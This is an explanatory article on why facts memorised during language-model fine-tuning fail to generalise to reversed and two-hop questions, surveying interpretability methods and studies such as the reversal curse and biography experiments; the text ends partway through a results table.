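# Why Facts Memorised in Fine-Tuning Can Fail to Generalise, and What Grokking Has to Do with It

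## How a language model stores a fact and how its use is tested

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it, among other things, to add facts that were missing from the original training data. A fine-tuned model can learn to recite such a fact without error and still fail to use it when asked about it in a different way. Researchers have examined the internal workings of models to find out why. The failure can be compared with grokking, in which a model starts to generalise only after training has continued long past the point at which it fitted its training data.

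Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned several small open models on facts from a biomedical knowledge base. One training question asks which gene or protein the embryo expresses (IGFBP3), and another asks which drug targets IGFBP3 (Mecasermin). The test question, which is not in the training data, asks which drug targets the genes or proteins that the embryo expresses. The two facts together imply that Mecasermin is an answer. An embryo expresses thousands of genes, so the scoring accepted any answer on record for the question. After fine-tuning on 1,000 facts of this sort, the model Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions but only 11.4% of the questions that join two facts. Before fine-tuning, it correctly answered 3.8% of a sample of single-fact questions, so nearly all of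 the facts were new to it.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, for instance, becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". A lookup table turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. The vector then goes through a stack of layers (36 in Qwen2.5-3B), and each layer adds something to it. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer.

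Every layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part (the literature often calls the latter an MLP). Attention brings in information from other tokens. The feed-forward part works on each token separately. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the hidden state $x$ of token $i$ after layer $\ell$ as a running sum,

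$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell},$$

where $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the feed-forward part. After the last layer the model converts the hidden state of the last token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and from these it picks the next token.

When a language model processes a token, each layer can use information only from lower layers, and only from that token and the ones before it. If an intermediate result first appears in layer 20, layers 1 to 19 cannot use it at that token. But the model starts again from the first layer for each new token, so if it writes out its reasoning before its answer (chain of thought), it can feed that result back in as text. Researchers who want to know what the weights alone can do therefore make the model answer immediately, without chain of thought.

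The weights are the numbers in the matrices that the attention and feed-forward parts use to compute. Fine-tuning adjusts them, example by example, to make the right answer more probable. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes them and trains small added matrices. For a frozen $d \times d$ matrix $W$, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ ($d \times r$) and $A$ ($r \times d$), so the layer computes with $W + BA$, up to a constant factor on $BA$. For $d$ = 2,048 and $r$ = 8, $W$ holds about 4.2 million numbers, and $A$ and $B$ together hold about 33,000. Dai and colleagues used $r$ = 8 and attached such pairs to the attention and feed-forward matrices of every layer.

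Both methods store the new fact in weights, either the model's original weights or added ones. Parametric recall means producing a fact from the weights when the prompt doesn't contain it.

### Reading and changing hidden states

A hidden state is a list of a few thousand numbers that nobody can read directly. The logit lens is a way to try to interpret it that needs little computation. It converts a hidden state from the middle of the model into vocabulary scores as if it were the last one. When Geva and colleagues applied it to a 48-layer version of GPT-2, the state at the end of the name "Iron Man" after layer 40 gave high scores to "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark", along with some less helpful tokens such as "3" and "2020". A result like this shows that the state contains information about the subject in a form close to the model's output vocabulary, but it doesn't show whether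 the model goes on to use that information. Finding no related tokens is even less conclusive, because the conversion fits the last layers and is only an approximation elsewhere, especially in early layers, as Geva and colleagues warn.

Causal tracing tests whether a model uses a particular hidden state to produce an answer, by damaging the model's computation and then restoring that state. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) developed the method for facts. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the model is given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" and assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. In a second run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the tokens in "The Space Needle", and the probability drops to 0.001. In a third run, the researcher keeps the noise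 but overwrites the hidden state of one token at one layer (in practice often several neighbouring layers) with its value from the undamaged run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state carried information necessary for the answer.

Meng and colleagues ran the procedure on 1,000 statements in the same large version of GPT-2. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the hidden state of the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the feed-forward contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only the attention contribution recovered 1.6. They inferred that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model store facts about the subject.

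If the inference held for individual facts, the layer with the strongest trace for a fact should also be the best layer for overwriting it. Hase and colleagues checked this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, using the editing method of Meng and colleagues, which alters a single feed-forward matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. The edits scored above 96% on average at every layer they tried except the last. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the trace for the particular fact raised that figure to 94.8%. So a strong trace shows where information about the answer is present during a run, but it is poor evidence about which weights to change.

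Causal tracing is a form of patching, which means copying a hidden state from one place or run into another and seeing what the model then outputs. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) used patching to find which layers a name must pass through before the model can answer. Their example pairs "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which should yield "German", with the same prompt about Bill Gates, which yields "English". They sent the embedding of "Angela Merkel" directly to a higher layer and filled the skipped layers with states from the Bill Gates run. Sending it to layer 5 produced "English", so the jump had skipped a necessary step. Sending it to layer 4 produced "German", and the name's state could then be sent from there directly to layer 8.

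A successful patch shows that the copied state, in its new location and given the rest of that run, is enough to produce the answer. It doesn't show whether the model normally produces the answer this way. The same limit applies to self-patching, Dai and colleagues' variant, which copies a state from one layer to another within the same fine-tuned model.

### How a model recalls a fact

The usual account of how a language model recalls facts stored in its parameters comes from Geva and colleagues. Their example is the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple".

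1. In the early and middle layers, information about the subject builds up at the last token of its name, "Music". The feed-forward parts supply most of it, and they supply many facts at once, whether or not the prompt calls for them.
2. The relation, here "is owned by", passes to the last token of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention at the last token picks out of the subject's hidden state the one attribute that fits the relation, and the model outputs it.

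Geva and colleagues tested the account by cutting connections in GPT-2 and GPT-J. When they stopped the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Cutting it off from the rest of the prompt lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect at lower layers, which is why the relation comes before the subject in the list. To test the first step, they measured what share of the top 50 logit-lens words at the subject's last token were related to the subject. This share fell by about 88% when they switched off the early feed-forward parts at that token, but by less than 30% when they switched off attention. The third step does more than copy, since the right attribute ranked on average around 1,000th among the logit-lens words for the subject's state before the attention update put it first. They saw such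 an update in 68.2% of GPT-2's answers, so the account fits the remaining answers less well.

Later papers still support this outline, although both of those models are now old. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as the standard account, but adds that several mechanisms sum their contributions. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the attention-cutting test and found that subject and relation reach the last token in layers 10 to 20, for both English and non-English prompts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) tracks attention during training and reports a pattern in the first attention layers that is consistent with their passing on the relation. In the idealised case in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026), a feed-forward layer likewise retrieves "plays basketball" at the token "Jordan", and an attention head carries it to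 the end of the prompt.

The idea that a fact is stored in one place has not held up. Hochman and colleagues ran 2,000 prompts through each of two newer models. They confirmed that work on the subject's name finishes early, on average after layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and after layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. But this work took several layers, and a third of the routes in LLaMA and more than three quarters in Qwen skipped at least one layer. In about 80% of cases, they could also make the model produce the answer through a second, longer route that ended much deeper in the model. They acknowledge that these backup routes may play no part in an ordinary run. Still, their results suggest that edits succeed in so many layers because an edit can work at any step the computation depends on, wherever the fact is stored.

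The roles of attention and feed-forward layers also vary between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the earlier tests on GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models. Early feed-forward layers mattered most in GPT and LLaMA, as before, but early attention layers mattered more in Qwen and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. Restoring those attention layers had a large effect, while severing them had almost none. A third test, which blocked their output altogether, supported the first result. The finding is tentative because the sample was only 100 facts per model, but it matters here because both Choe and colleagues and Dai and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-1.5B.

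*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) offers a competing account of what the feed-forward layer does. The researchers trained a single-layer transformer on random facts and found that the subjects' embeddings stored the facts, while the feed-forward layer selected among them according to the relation. When they gave the subjects suitable new embeddings and left the feed-forward layer unchanged, it immediately worked on facts it had never processed. It is unclear how far this applies to large models, where a name like Pietro Mennea has no embedding of its own. The account also cannot fully explain how facts were stored in the LoRA runs of Dai and colleagues, which left the embeddings unchanged.

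Most of this evidence concerns facts that a model learned in pretraining and already answers correctly. It does not establish whether the model uses the same mechanism to retrieve facts learned in fine-tuning, and testing recall alone cannot establish this either.

### From rewording to joining facts

Researchers test whether a model can use a fact by asking questions that differ increasingly from the training text. The smallest change is rewording. A model that learned to complete "Paris is located in" should also complete "Paris is situated in". Hase and colleagues put unrelated text before the reworded prompt to check that the answer does not depend on the exact wording. They also check that an edit does not change facts it should not affect. After an edit to the location of Paris, the model should still place Marseille in France.

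After a model learns that the embryo expresses IGFBP3, a reversed question gives it IGFBP3 and asks for the embryo. The model doesn't have to add or combine anything, and the two directions hardly differ for a person who understands the sentence. On the account above, they differ a good deal for a transformer, because it must find the fact at the tokens of "IGFBP3", where training may never have put it.

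Two-hop questions need two facts in sequence. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, give the example of Barack, whose wife is Michelle, who was born in 1964; the model has to complete "Barack's wife is born in". Each of the two given facts is an atomic fact, a single subject, relation and object. The conclusion is an inferred fact, which follows by the rule

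$$(h, r_1, b) \wedge (b, r_2, t) \Rightarrow (h, r_1, r_2, t).$$

Here $h$ is Barack, $t$ is 1964, and $b$ is Michelle, the bridge entity, who is the answer to the first hop and the subject of the second. Her name does not appear in the question. Without chain of thought, the model has to retrieve Michelle in its earlier layers and look up her birth year in the later ones.

Dai and colleagues also tested intersection questions, which require a model to recall facts about two subjects and find what they share. In one example, they trained models on the facts that the protein ALB carries the drug Acitretin and that it carries the drug Propiolactone, along with a distractor (tinnitus is a side effect of Acitretin), then asked which gene or protein carries both drugs. Qwen2.5-3B answered 79.8% of the intersection questions correctly but only 11.4% of the two-hop questions, even though intersection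 questions seem harder. This is probably because ALB is already the memorised answer to each single-fact question, so a model that recalled either fact and ignored the other drug would still be right. In the embryo question, a model that gave the answer to the first hop, IGFBP3, would be wrong.

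## Learning "A is B" without learning "B is A"

A language model that has learned a fact in one direction often cannot answer a question that runs in the other direction. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this failure and tested it with facts about fictitious people. GPT-4 generated the names and descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", so the facts could not have appeared in the pretraining data. Thirty facts always appeared with the name first, and another thirty always with the description first. A further thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the models examples of facts that can be reversed. Each fact had 30 paraphrases per order, making 3,600 short training texts in total.

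The largest model they fine-tuned was GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. When a question kept the order of the training text, the model gave the right description for 50.0% of the names and the right name for 96.7% of the descriptions. When the question reversed the order, it scored 0.0% on the facts it had learned name first and 0.1% on those it had learned description first.

A model can know something about an answer without ranking it first, so Berglund and colleagues also compared probabilities. They gave the fine-tuned models a description and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no significant difference in any of 12 fine-tuning runs across four sizes of GPT-3. As far as this test could detect, training in one direction had taught the models nothing about the other. A larger dataset of 40,000 documents did not help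 the smallest GPT-3 model either.

"The Reversal Curse" also tested GPT-4 on real people, without any fine-tuning. GPT-4 could name a parent of a well-known celebrity 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When given the parent's name from these pairs, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurs in GPT-4's training data, and GPT-4 may have been trained to avoid questions about private individuals. However, Llama-1 models without such safety training were also much better at naming the parent.

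Berglund and colleagues only sketched an explanation. Training a model on "A is B" may add information about B to its representation of A. The training need not add information about A to the representation of B, because the model never had to predict A from B.

### Why the reverse weights stay at zero

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, turned this idea into a theorem about a very small transformer. It has one attention layer and no feed-forward part, so everything it learns sits in a single matrix $W$, the product of the attention layer's output and value matrices. The input is an entity $s$ and a relation $r$, such as "Alice" and "husband". Attention gives them equal weight, and the scores of all possible answers are

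$$\tfrac{1}{2} W z_s + \tfrac{1}{2} W z_r,$$

where $z_s$ and $z_r$ are their embeddings. Every entity has its own coordinate in the embedding, so each column of $W$ holds what one input contributes, and each row belongs to one possible answer. The embedding of "wife" is the exact negative of the embedding of "husband". This assumption is generous, since it builds in from the start that the two relations are opposites.

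Many different matrices would fit the training facts. Ma and colleagues rely on an earlier result that gradient descent, if it takes small steps for long enough, approaches, up to scale, the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that score each right answer at least 1 point above every wrong one. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values. It measures the matrix's overall size, and minimising it favours matrices with few independent patterns.

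Suppose there are two couples, Alice and Bob, and Carol and Dan, and the training data consist only of "Alice's husband is Bob" and "Carol's husband is Dan". The solution in the proof then works out to these weights:

| Answer | Input: Alice | Input: Carol | Input: Bob | Input: Dan | Input: husband |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −1/12 | −1/12 | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |
| Carol | −1/12 | −1/12 | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |
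| Bob | 7/12 | −5/12 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Dan | −5/12 | 7/12 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

The model answers "Alice's husband" by adding the columns for Alice and "husband" (the factor of ½ doesn't affect the ranking). Bob gets 7/12 + 1/6 = 3/4 and everyone else gets −1/4, so the model answers Bob. For "Bob's wife", it takes the column for Bob, which is all zeros, and subtracts the column for "husband". Alice and Carol both get 1/6, while Bob and Dan both get −1/6. The model therefore ranks the two women above the two men, but gives Bob's wife the same score as the other woman. The theorem covers two or more couples, provided the best matrix is unique. The tie between candidate wives agrees with Berglund and colleagues' finding that the right name was no more probable than a random one.

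The column for Bob stays empty because Bob appears in the training data only as an answer. To see what it would cost to fill it, let $l$ be the strength of the forward link from wife to husband, meaning the weight for the right partner minus the weight for the wrong one. Let $g$ be the strength of the reverse link, and let $f$ and $m$ be the strengths of the links from each woman to herself and from each man to himself. For two couples, the part of the nuclear norm that depends on telling the couples apart is

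$$\sqrt{f^2 + g^2 + l^2 + m^2 + 2\,|fm - gl|}.$$

Forward training requires $l = 1$ and leaves $f$ and $m$ at 0. The expression then equals $1 + g$ for any $g \geq 0$, so a reverse link only increases it, and the smallest solution has $g = 0$.

### Adding examples of the form "A is A"

The same formula suggests a repair. Ma and colleagues add statements that map every entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which they call an identity bridge. These statements contain no information about who is married to whom, but they force $f$ and $m$ up to at least 1. With $f = m = l = 1$, the expression equals $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24, if the reverse link is empty ($g = 0$), and 2 if $g = 1$. Filling in the reverse link now makes the matrix smaller, because one repeated pattern replaces two independent ones. Other terms in the norm also affect the exact value of $g$, but a second theorem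 shows that the right wife always gets the highest score. With the repair, a one-layer model trained on ten pairs answered all the reversed questions correctly.

The method worked less well in a real language model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 random pairs of names, once as husbands and wives and once as parents and children. The model answered 0% of reversed questions correctly after training on forward facts alone, and about 50% with their method. But the plain sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work. They had to rewrite it as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", keep "The name of Bob is Bob", and repeat each forward fact six times. The training data then state that "Alice's husband" has the name Bob and the wife Alice. They give only a name for "Bob", so the model has to infer that Bob's wife is Alice.

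The rewritten sentence still adds no new fact, but it makes Alice the answer to a question about a wife. If the model already represents "Alice's husband" as Bob when it processes the sentence, training on it teaches something close to the missing link from Bob to Alice. This may be why the rewriting matters so much, and it makes the repair look less like inference from forward facts alone.

Accuracy was close to 100% when each "name" was a one-token number, but about 10% for three-token names. It also varied with weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training and so pushes training towards matrices with a small nuclear norm. It was 12% at a weight decay of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45.

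### The same entity as subject and as answer

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute the failure to how models represent entities. They first trained GPT-2-style transformers on facts in which each entity had a single learnable embedding and no name. The training data contained both directions of every fact for one set of entities, but only one direction for a second set. The models learned to supply the missing directions, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.975 (a score of 1 means the right answer always comes first, and 0.5 means it always comes second). Wang and Sun then gave every entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, and trained on the names in the usual way. Accuracy on reversed facts was 0.0% at every depth they tried.

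They propose two causes. One is inconsistency. A model recognises Bob as a subject in its lower layers, from the tokens of his name, but when Bob is the answer, it forms a representation of him in its upper layers. Ordinary training doesn't require these two representations to match, so what the model learns about Bob as an answer may not be available when he is the subject. (The same mismatch can affect the bridge entity in a two-hop question.)

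The other cause is entanglement, which means that learning about one entity disturbs the representation of another. Let $a$ and $b$ be the representations of two entities, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the feed-forward activations that produce them. In a simplified layer, one training step of size $\eta$ on a loss $L$ changes $a$ by

$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2 \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} - \eta\,(\alpha^{\top}\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}.$$

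The first term is the intended correction. The second changes $a$ as a side effect of correcting $b$, and it grows with the overlap between the two sets of activations. This overlap is likely to be large for people with similar names.

To test for inconsistency, Wang and Sun built a model that predicts the representation of the next entity instead of the next token, so it has to represent an entity the same way whether the entity is the subject or the answer. This model did learn to reverse facts when entities were given by name. As entanglement would predict, it did worse as they made it deeper or let more entities share a first name or surname. Adding a memory layer that keeps the entities separate improved it considerably, but did not help a standard transformer. These designs show that inconsistency and entanglement both matter in this setting. They are not yet a general remedy, because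 Wang and Sun had to specify in advance where in the model the entities are represented, and the memory layer assumes that no entity has two names.

The two explanations probably apply to different parts of the problem. In the one-layer model of Ma and colleagues, Bob has the same embedding as subject and as answer, so there is nothing to bind, but the model still fails to infer the reversed fact. Consistent representations are therefore not enough if the training data contain no reversed examples. Berglund and colleagues did include reversed examples of other facts, and their models still failed. The one-layer theorem doesn't cover that result, but the binding account does, and it also fits the sharp drop in accuracy that Ma and colleagues found for longer names.

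### Training in both directions

A more direct remedy is to make the model predict A from B during training. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, used GLM, a family of models that can train either on next-token prediction or on filling in blanks using the text on both sides. They fine-tuned it on sentences about Berglund and colleagues' fictitious people that put the name before the description, then gave it the description and asked for the name. The versions with 2 billion and 10 billion parameters both scored 0% after training on next-token prediction, but 88% and 74% after training on blank-filling. Lv and colleagues also adapted Llama to train in a similar way, which raised its accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

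Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, kept next-token prediction but changed the training text. Their models trained on every passage twice, once as written and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. A sentence that starts with "Cruise" and ends with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" therefore also appears with the two names in the opposite order. In Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, accuracy at naming a fictitious person from a description rose from 0% to 89.7%. It rose to 99.0% when the text was instead cut at random into segments of up to 25 tokens and the order of the segments was reversed.

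The pieces of text kept in their original order have to be as long as the answer. When the model had to produce a whole description from a name, it scored 6.0% if only names had been kept intact in training, and 70.0% if random segments had been. In a test with invented code words, reversing the order of all the words gave 95.8% for two-word names but 2.0% for five-word names. Keeping the names whole gave 100% for both.

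These methods clearly improve the answers. A model might store one fact that it can use in either direction, or it might store a second fact for the reverse question. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked for evidence of a single stored fact and found little. They compared BERT, an older model that fills in masked words using the text on both sides, with Gemma-3 4B, which they trained to rewrite a passage in full after reading a copy with gaps. On the fictitious celebrities, BERT answered 86.4% of the reversed questions correctly and Gemma 45.0%. When they changed the training so that the model never had to predict the name it would later be asked for, both scores fell to 0%.

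Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined the feed-forward activations at the point where a model produces its answer. The state for a fact was far from the state for its reverse. The two states should differ somewhat because they lead to different words, but a shared representation should bring them closer together than the states for two unrelated facts. In the BERT-type training, a fact was about as far from its reverse as from an unrelated fact. In the Gemma-type training, a linear classifier given the difference between two states could not tell whether it came from a fact and its reverse or from two unrelated facts. In the BERT-type training, the classifier mainly confused reversals with other facts about the same entity. The researchers conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries. The distance measurements covered only 20 facts, and a linear classifier would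 miss a more complicated connection between the two directions.

If they are right, masking and reverse training work by teaching the model the link from B to A separately for each fact. The model does generalise a little beyond the exact wording. In one dataset, it was trained to fill the gap in "___ are more dangerous than glon" and tested on completing "glon are less dangerous than". But the model doesn't learn the link from B to A when it learns a fact through ordinary next-token training, without a reversed or masked copy.

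### The same fact in the prompt

Models that fail to reverse a fact stored in their weights can usually reverse it when it is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 each of their invented facts in a prompt, with three worked examples, and asked for it in the other order. Accuracy was between 96.67% and 100% at every model size. So the models can reverse a fact, but after fine-tuning on "A is B" they can't retrieve it when given B. In a prompt, both names are present as tokens, and attention can probably link them in either direction.

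However, recalling one fact from a prompt is a much easier test than learning from thousands of training sentences. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison fairer by using the same data for both. The researchers either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset or placed the dataset in its prompt, including only one document in eight for the largest datasets. They counted the candidate answer to which the model gave the highest probability as its choice, and did not list the candidates in the prompt.

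For the 3,600 sentences about fictitious celebrities, the model chose between the right name and three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%. With the dataset in the prompt, it was almost always right. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero because it always chose names that had appeared as answers in training. The prompt's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller on 100 comparisons between invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Lampinen and colleagues suggest that nonsense words may interfere with reasoning over a long prompt.

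Fine-tuning generalised partly to reversals on their largest dataset, which describes 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles, with invented words in place of the real ones. The fine-tuned model did better than chance on reversed facts, though worse than when the articles were given in the prompt. Related facts probably helped it beat chance. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can associate eagles with birds without reversing the first sentence. When the training data stated only which larger category a category belongs to, questions about its other properties remained hard under both methods.

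Lampinen and colleagues then used the prompt to improve the fine-tuning data. They had a language model rephrase and reverse individual sentences, and draw conclusions from each document with the rest of the dataset in view. They added the results to the training set. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set was nearly as accurate as prompting on the celebrities, and more accurate in many of the tests on the animals and objects. The fine-tuned model still didn't work out the reversals from its weights, since the added text already contained them.

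## How the wording of the training text decides what is learned

Berglund and colleagues' models could not reverse a fact even after training on thirty paraphrases of it. Varied wording does help with the more basic task of answering an ordinary question about a fact that appeared in training only as a statement. How much it helps depends on what the model learns from the sentences.

### Co-occurrence and factual association

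Suppose a model trains on the sentence "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", about an invented country. Its loss on the last word is

$$-\log p(\text{Copperton} \mid \text{The capital city of Andoria is}),$$

which depends only on how probable the model makes "Copperton" at that point. The model can make it probable by learning how the city is related to the country. It can also do so by learning that "Copperton" tends to appear near "Andoria" and "capital", whatever the sentence says about them. Both bring the loss on the training text equally low. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, call the first a factual association and the second co-occurrence. They argue that models learn co-occurrence first because it is the simpler pattern. Once the loss has reached its minimum, almost no gradient remains to teach the model the relation.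 Earlier work that they cite describes a typical symptom: a model names Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Toronto" appears with "Canada" so often.

To tell the two apart, they compared probabilities after fine-tuning. For a country $h$, the relation $r$ and the right city $t$, they computed

$$\text{comparison ratio} = \frac{p(t \mid r, h)}{p(t' \mid r, h)}, \qquad \text{negation ratio} = \frac{p(t \mid r, h)}{p(t \mid \neg r, h)},$$

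where $t'$ is some other city and $\neg r$ means that the prompt says "is not" instead of "is". A model that has learned the relation should score high on both. If it has learned only co-occurrence, the comparison ratio is high but the negation ratio is close to 1, because the same words appear in both prompts.

The training data contained 20 facts naming the capitals of invented countries and 20 naming the animal each capital is famous for. One version, the narrative text, stated every fact outright in ten different wordings, while the other, the referencing text, never stated any of them outright. In one of the referencing text's three templates, a passage gives a colour to each of four cities, including Copperton, and ends with the colour of "the capital city of Andoria". The other two templates are multiple-choice questions answered with a letter.

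Models trained on the narrative text had a high comparison ratio, but their negation ratio was close to 1 despite the ten wordings. Models trained on the referencing text had high ratios for both. Zhang, Li and Wu then asked the models questions without chain of thought, with five worked examples in each prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Llama 3 8B, narrative | Llama 3 8B, referencing | Gemma 7B, narrative | Gemma 7B, referencing |
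|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.0 |
| Multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 | 53.1 | 98.8 |
| Reversed question | 52.5 | 97.5 | 49.9 | 92.5 |
| Comparing two cities' animals | 65.0 | 84.0 | 55.0 | 68.0 |
| Two-hop question | 38.8 | 92.5 | 36.2 | 81.2 |

The multiple-choice scores deserve little weight. According to the paper's appendix, they are meaningless if the training text includes multiple-choice questions, and the researchers also used this test to choose the learning rate and number of epochs. The two-hop scores are more informative, since neither text states which animal belongs to which country, but the dataset contains only 20 two-hop chains.

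The explanation is also open to doubt. Within one passage of the referencing text, all four cities appear with Andoria equally often. Across passages, though, the other three cities change and Copperton stays, so Copperton still appears with Andoria most often. The word the model must predict at the end is now a colour that differs from passage to passage, so the model has to work out which city is the capital and then look up that city's colour. This is already a kind of two-hop question, with the second fact in the prompt. The referencing text may therefore work because it gives the model practice in using the capital as a bridge entity.

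### Resetting the upper layers

Zhang, Li and Wu also looked for the layers where each kind of learning took place. They reset the fine-tuned weights to their original values one layer after another, once from the bottom up and once from the top down, and recorded where accuracy fell. After training on the narrative text, accuracy on direct questions depended mainly on the middle layers, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions depended on the lowest third. After training on the referencing text, both depended on the lowest third.

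This test removes the learned changes themselves, so it is better evidence about storage than causal tracing. But it doesn't show that a fact becomes usable because it sits in the lower layers, since those layers can learn co-occurrence too. When the researchers trained only the lowest third of Llama 3 8B on the narrative text, the model answered every direct question, but its two-hop accuracy was 40.5%, only slightly above the 38.8% from training all layers.

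The layer results led them to a training method they call active forgetting. They fine-tune the model on the narrative text, reset the upper two thirds of its layers to their original weights, and fine-tune it again on the same text. The reset raises the loss, which gives the lower layers a training signal again. Two-hop accuracy in Llama 3 8B rose from 38.8% to 51.2%, well below the 92.5% achieved with the referencing text.

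On recent facts from Wikipedia, the differences were smaller. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 27.4% of the multi-hop questions before fine-tuning and 61.3% after training on ordinary statements. Active forgetting raised this to 66.2%, and the referencing text raised it to 74.6%. Many of these facts were not new to the model, which had correctly answered 81.3% of the single-fact questions before fine-tuning.

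### One biography or several

The best-known experiment on varied wording is older and concerns pretraining. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half. The models had memorised the biographies of this second group but had not been trained on questions about them.

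When each person had only one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the models answered 9.7% of the held-out questions correctly. They could recite the biographies almost perfectly, and they had learned the question format, since after full fine-tuning they answered close to 100% of the questions about the people it covered. A larger model that had gone through the biographies 1,350 times also failed. The models did better on birth dates, which always came directly after the name, and got 33% of those questions right.

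Five biographies per person, with different wording and shuffled sentences, raised accuracy to 96.6%. Shuffling the sentences helped more than rewording them. Five shuffled copies of the same sentences gave 70%, while five rewordings in a fixed order gave 41%. Shuffling didn't help when there was only one copy, where accuracy was 4.4%, because each person's sentences still had a single fixed order.

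To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear classifiers to predict each attribute from the model's last hidden states at six points in the biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, a classifier could predict the employer only about 2% of the time before the words directly preceding the employer's name, and almost 100% of the time at those words. So the model had linked the employer to everything that came before it, including the person's birth date and university. A question gives only the name, which isn't enough to trigger the memorised sequence. When the model had trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before the first of them appeared.

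A second test gave the model only the name and measured how well a classifier could then predict the person's attributes. The classifier's accuracy closely matched the fine-tuned model's accuracy in answering questions. In varied text, the words between the name and the employer kept changing, so the name was the only reliable cue. When two attributes always appeared in the same order, the model still tended to link the second to the first, such as the place of work to the employer rather than to the person.

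Varied biographies of some people can help a model answer questions about others who have only one biography each. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each and fine-tuned on questions about only the added people. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The models had apparently learned from the added group to attach attributes to names in general. Replacing the added biographies with a large corpus of ordinary text didn't help, so the added text had to be similar in form.

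### Biographies first, or biographies and questions together

Allen-Zhu and Li found another remedy that leaves the biographies unchanged. They pretrained models on one biography per person, together with questions about half of the people, and the models answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half correctly. The models first learned the answers about people whose questions were in the training data, then those people's biographies, and later the biographies and answers for everyone else. The method worked best with far more questions than biographies. In the main experiment, four out of five training entries were questions.

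Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* by fine-tuning models that already had ordinary pretraining. They used one biography for each of 10,000 invented people, and questions about 5,000 of them. Two-stage training used the biographies first and then the questions, while mixed training shuffled them together. A shorter version of their study, presented without peer review at a Japanese conference in March 2026, gives the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B on the held-out people. The columns follow the order of the biography.

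| Training | Birth date | Birth city | University | Job | Employer | Blood type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 78.9 | 47.8 | 21.7 | 19.1 | 16.4 | 31.3 | 35.9 |
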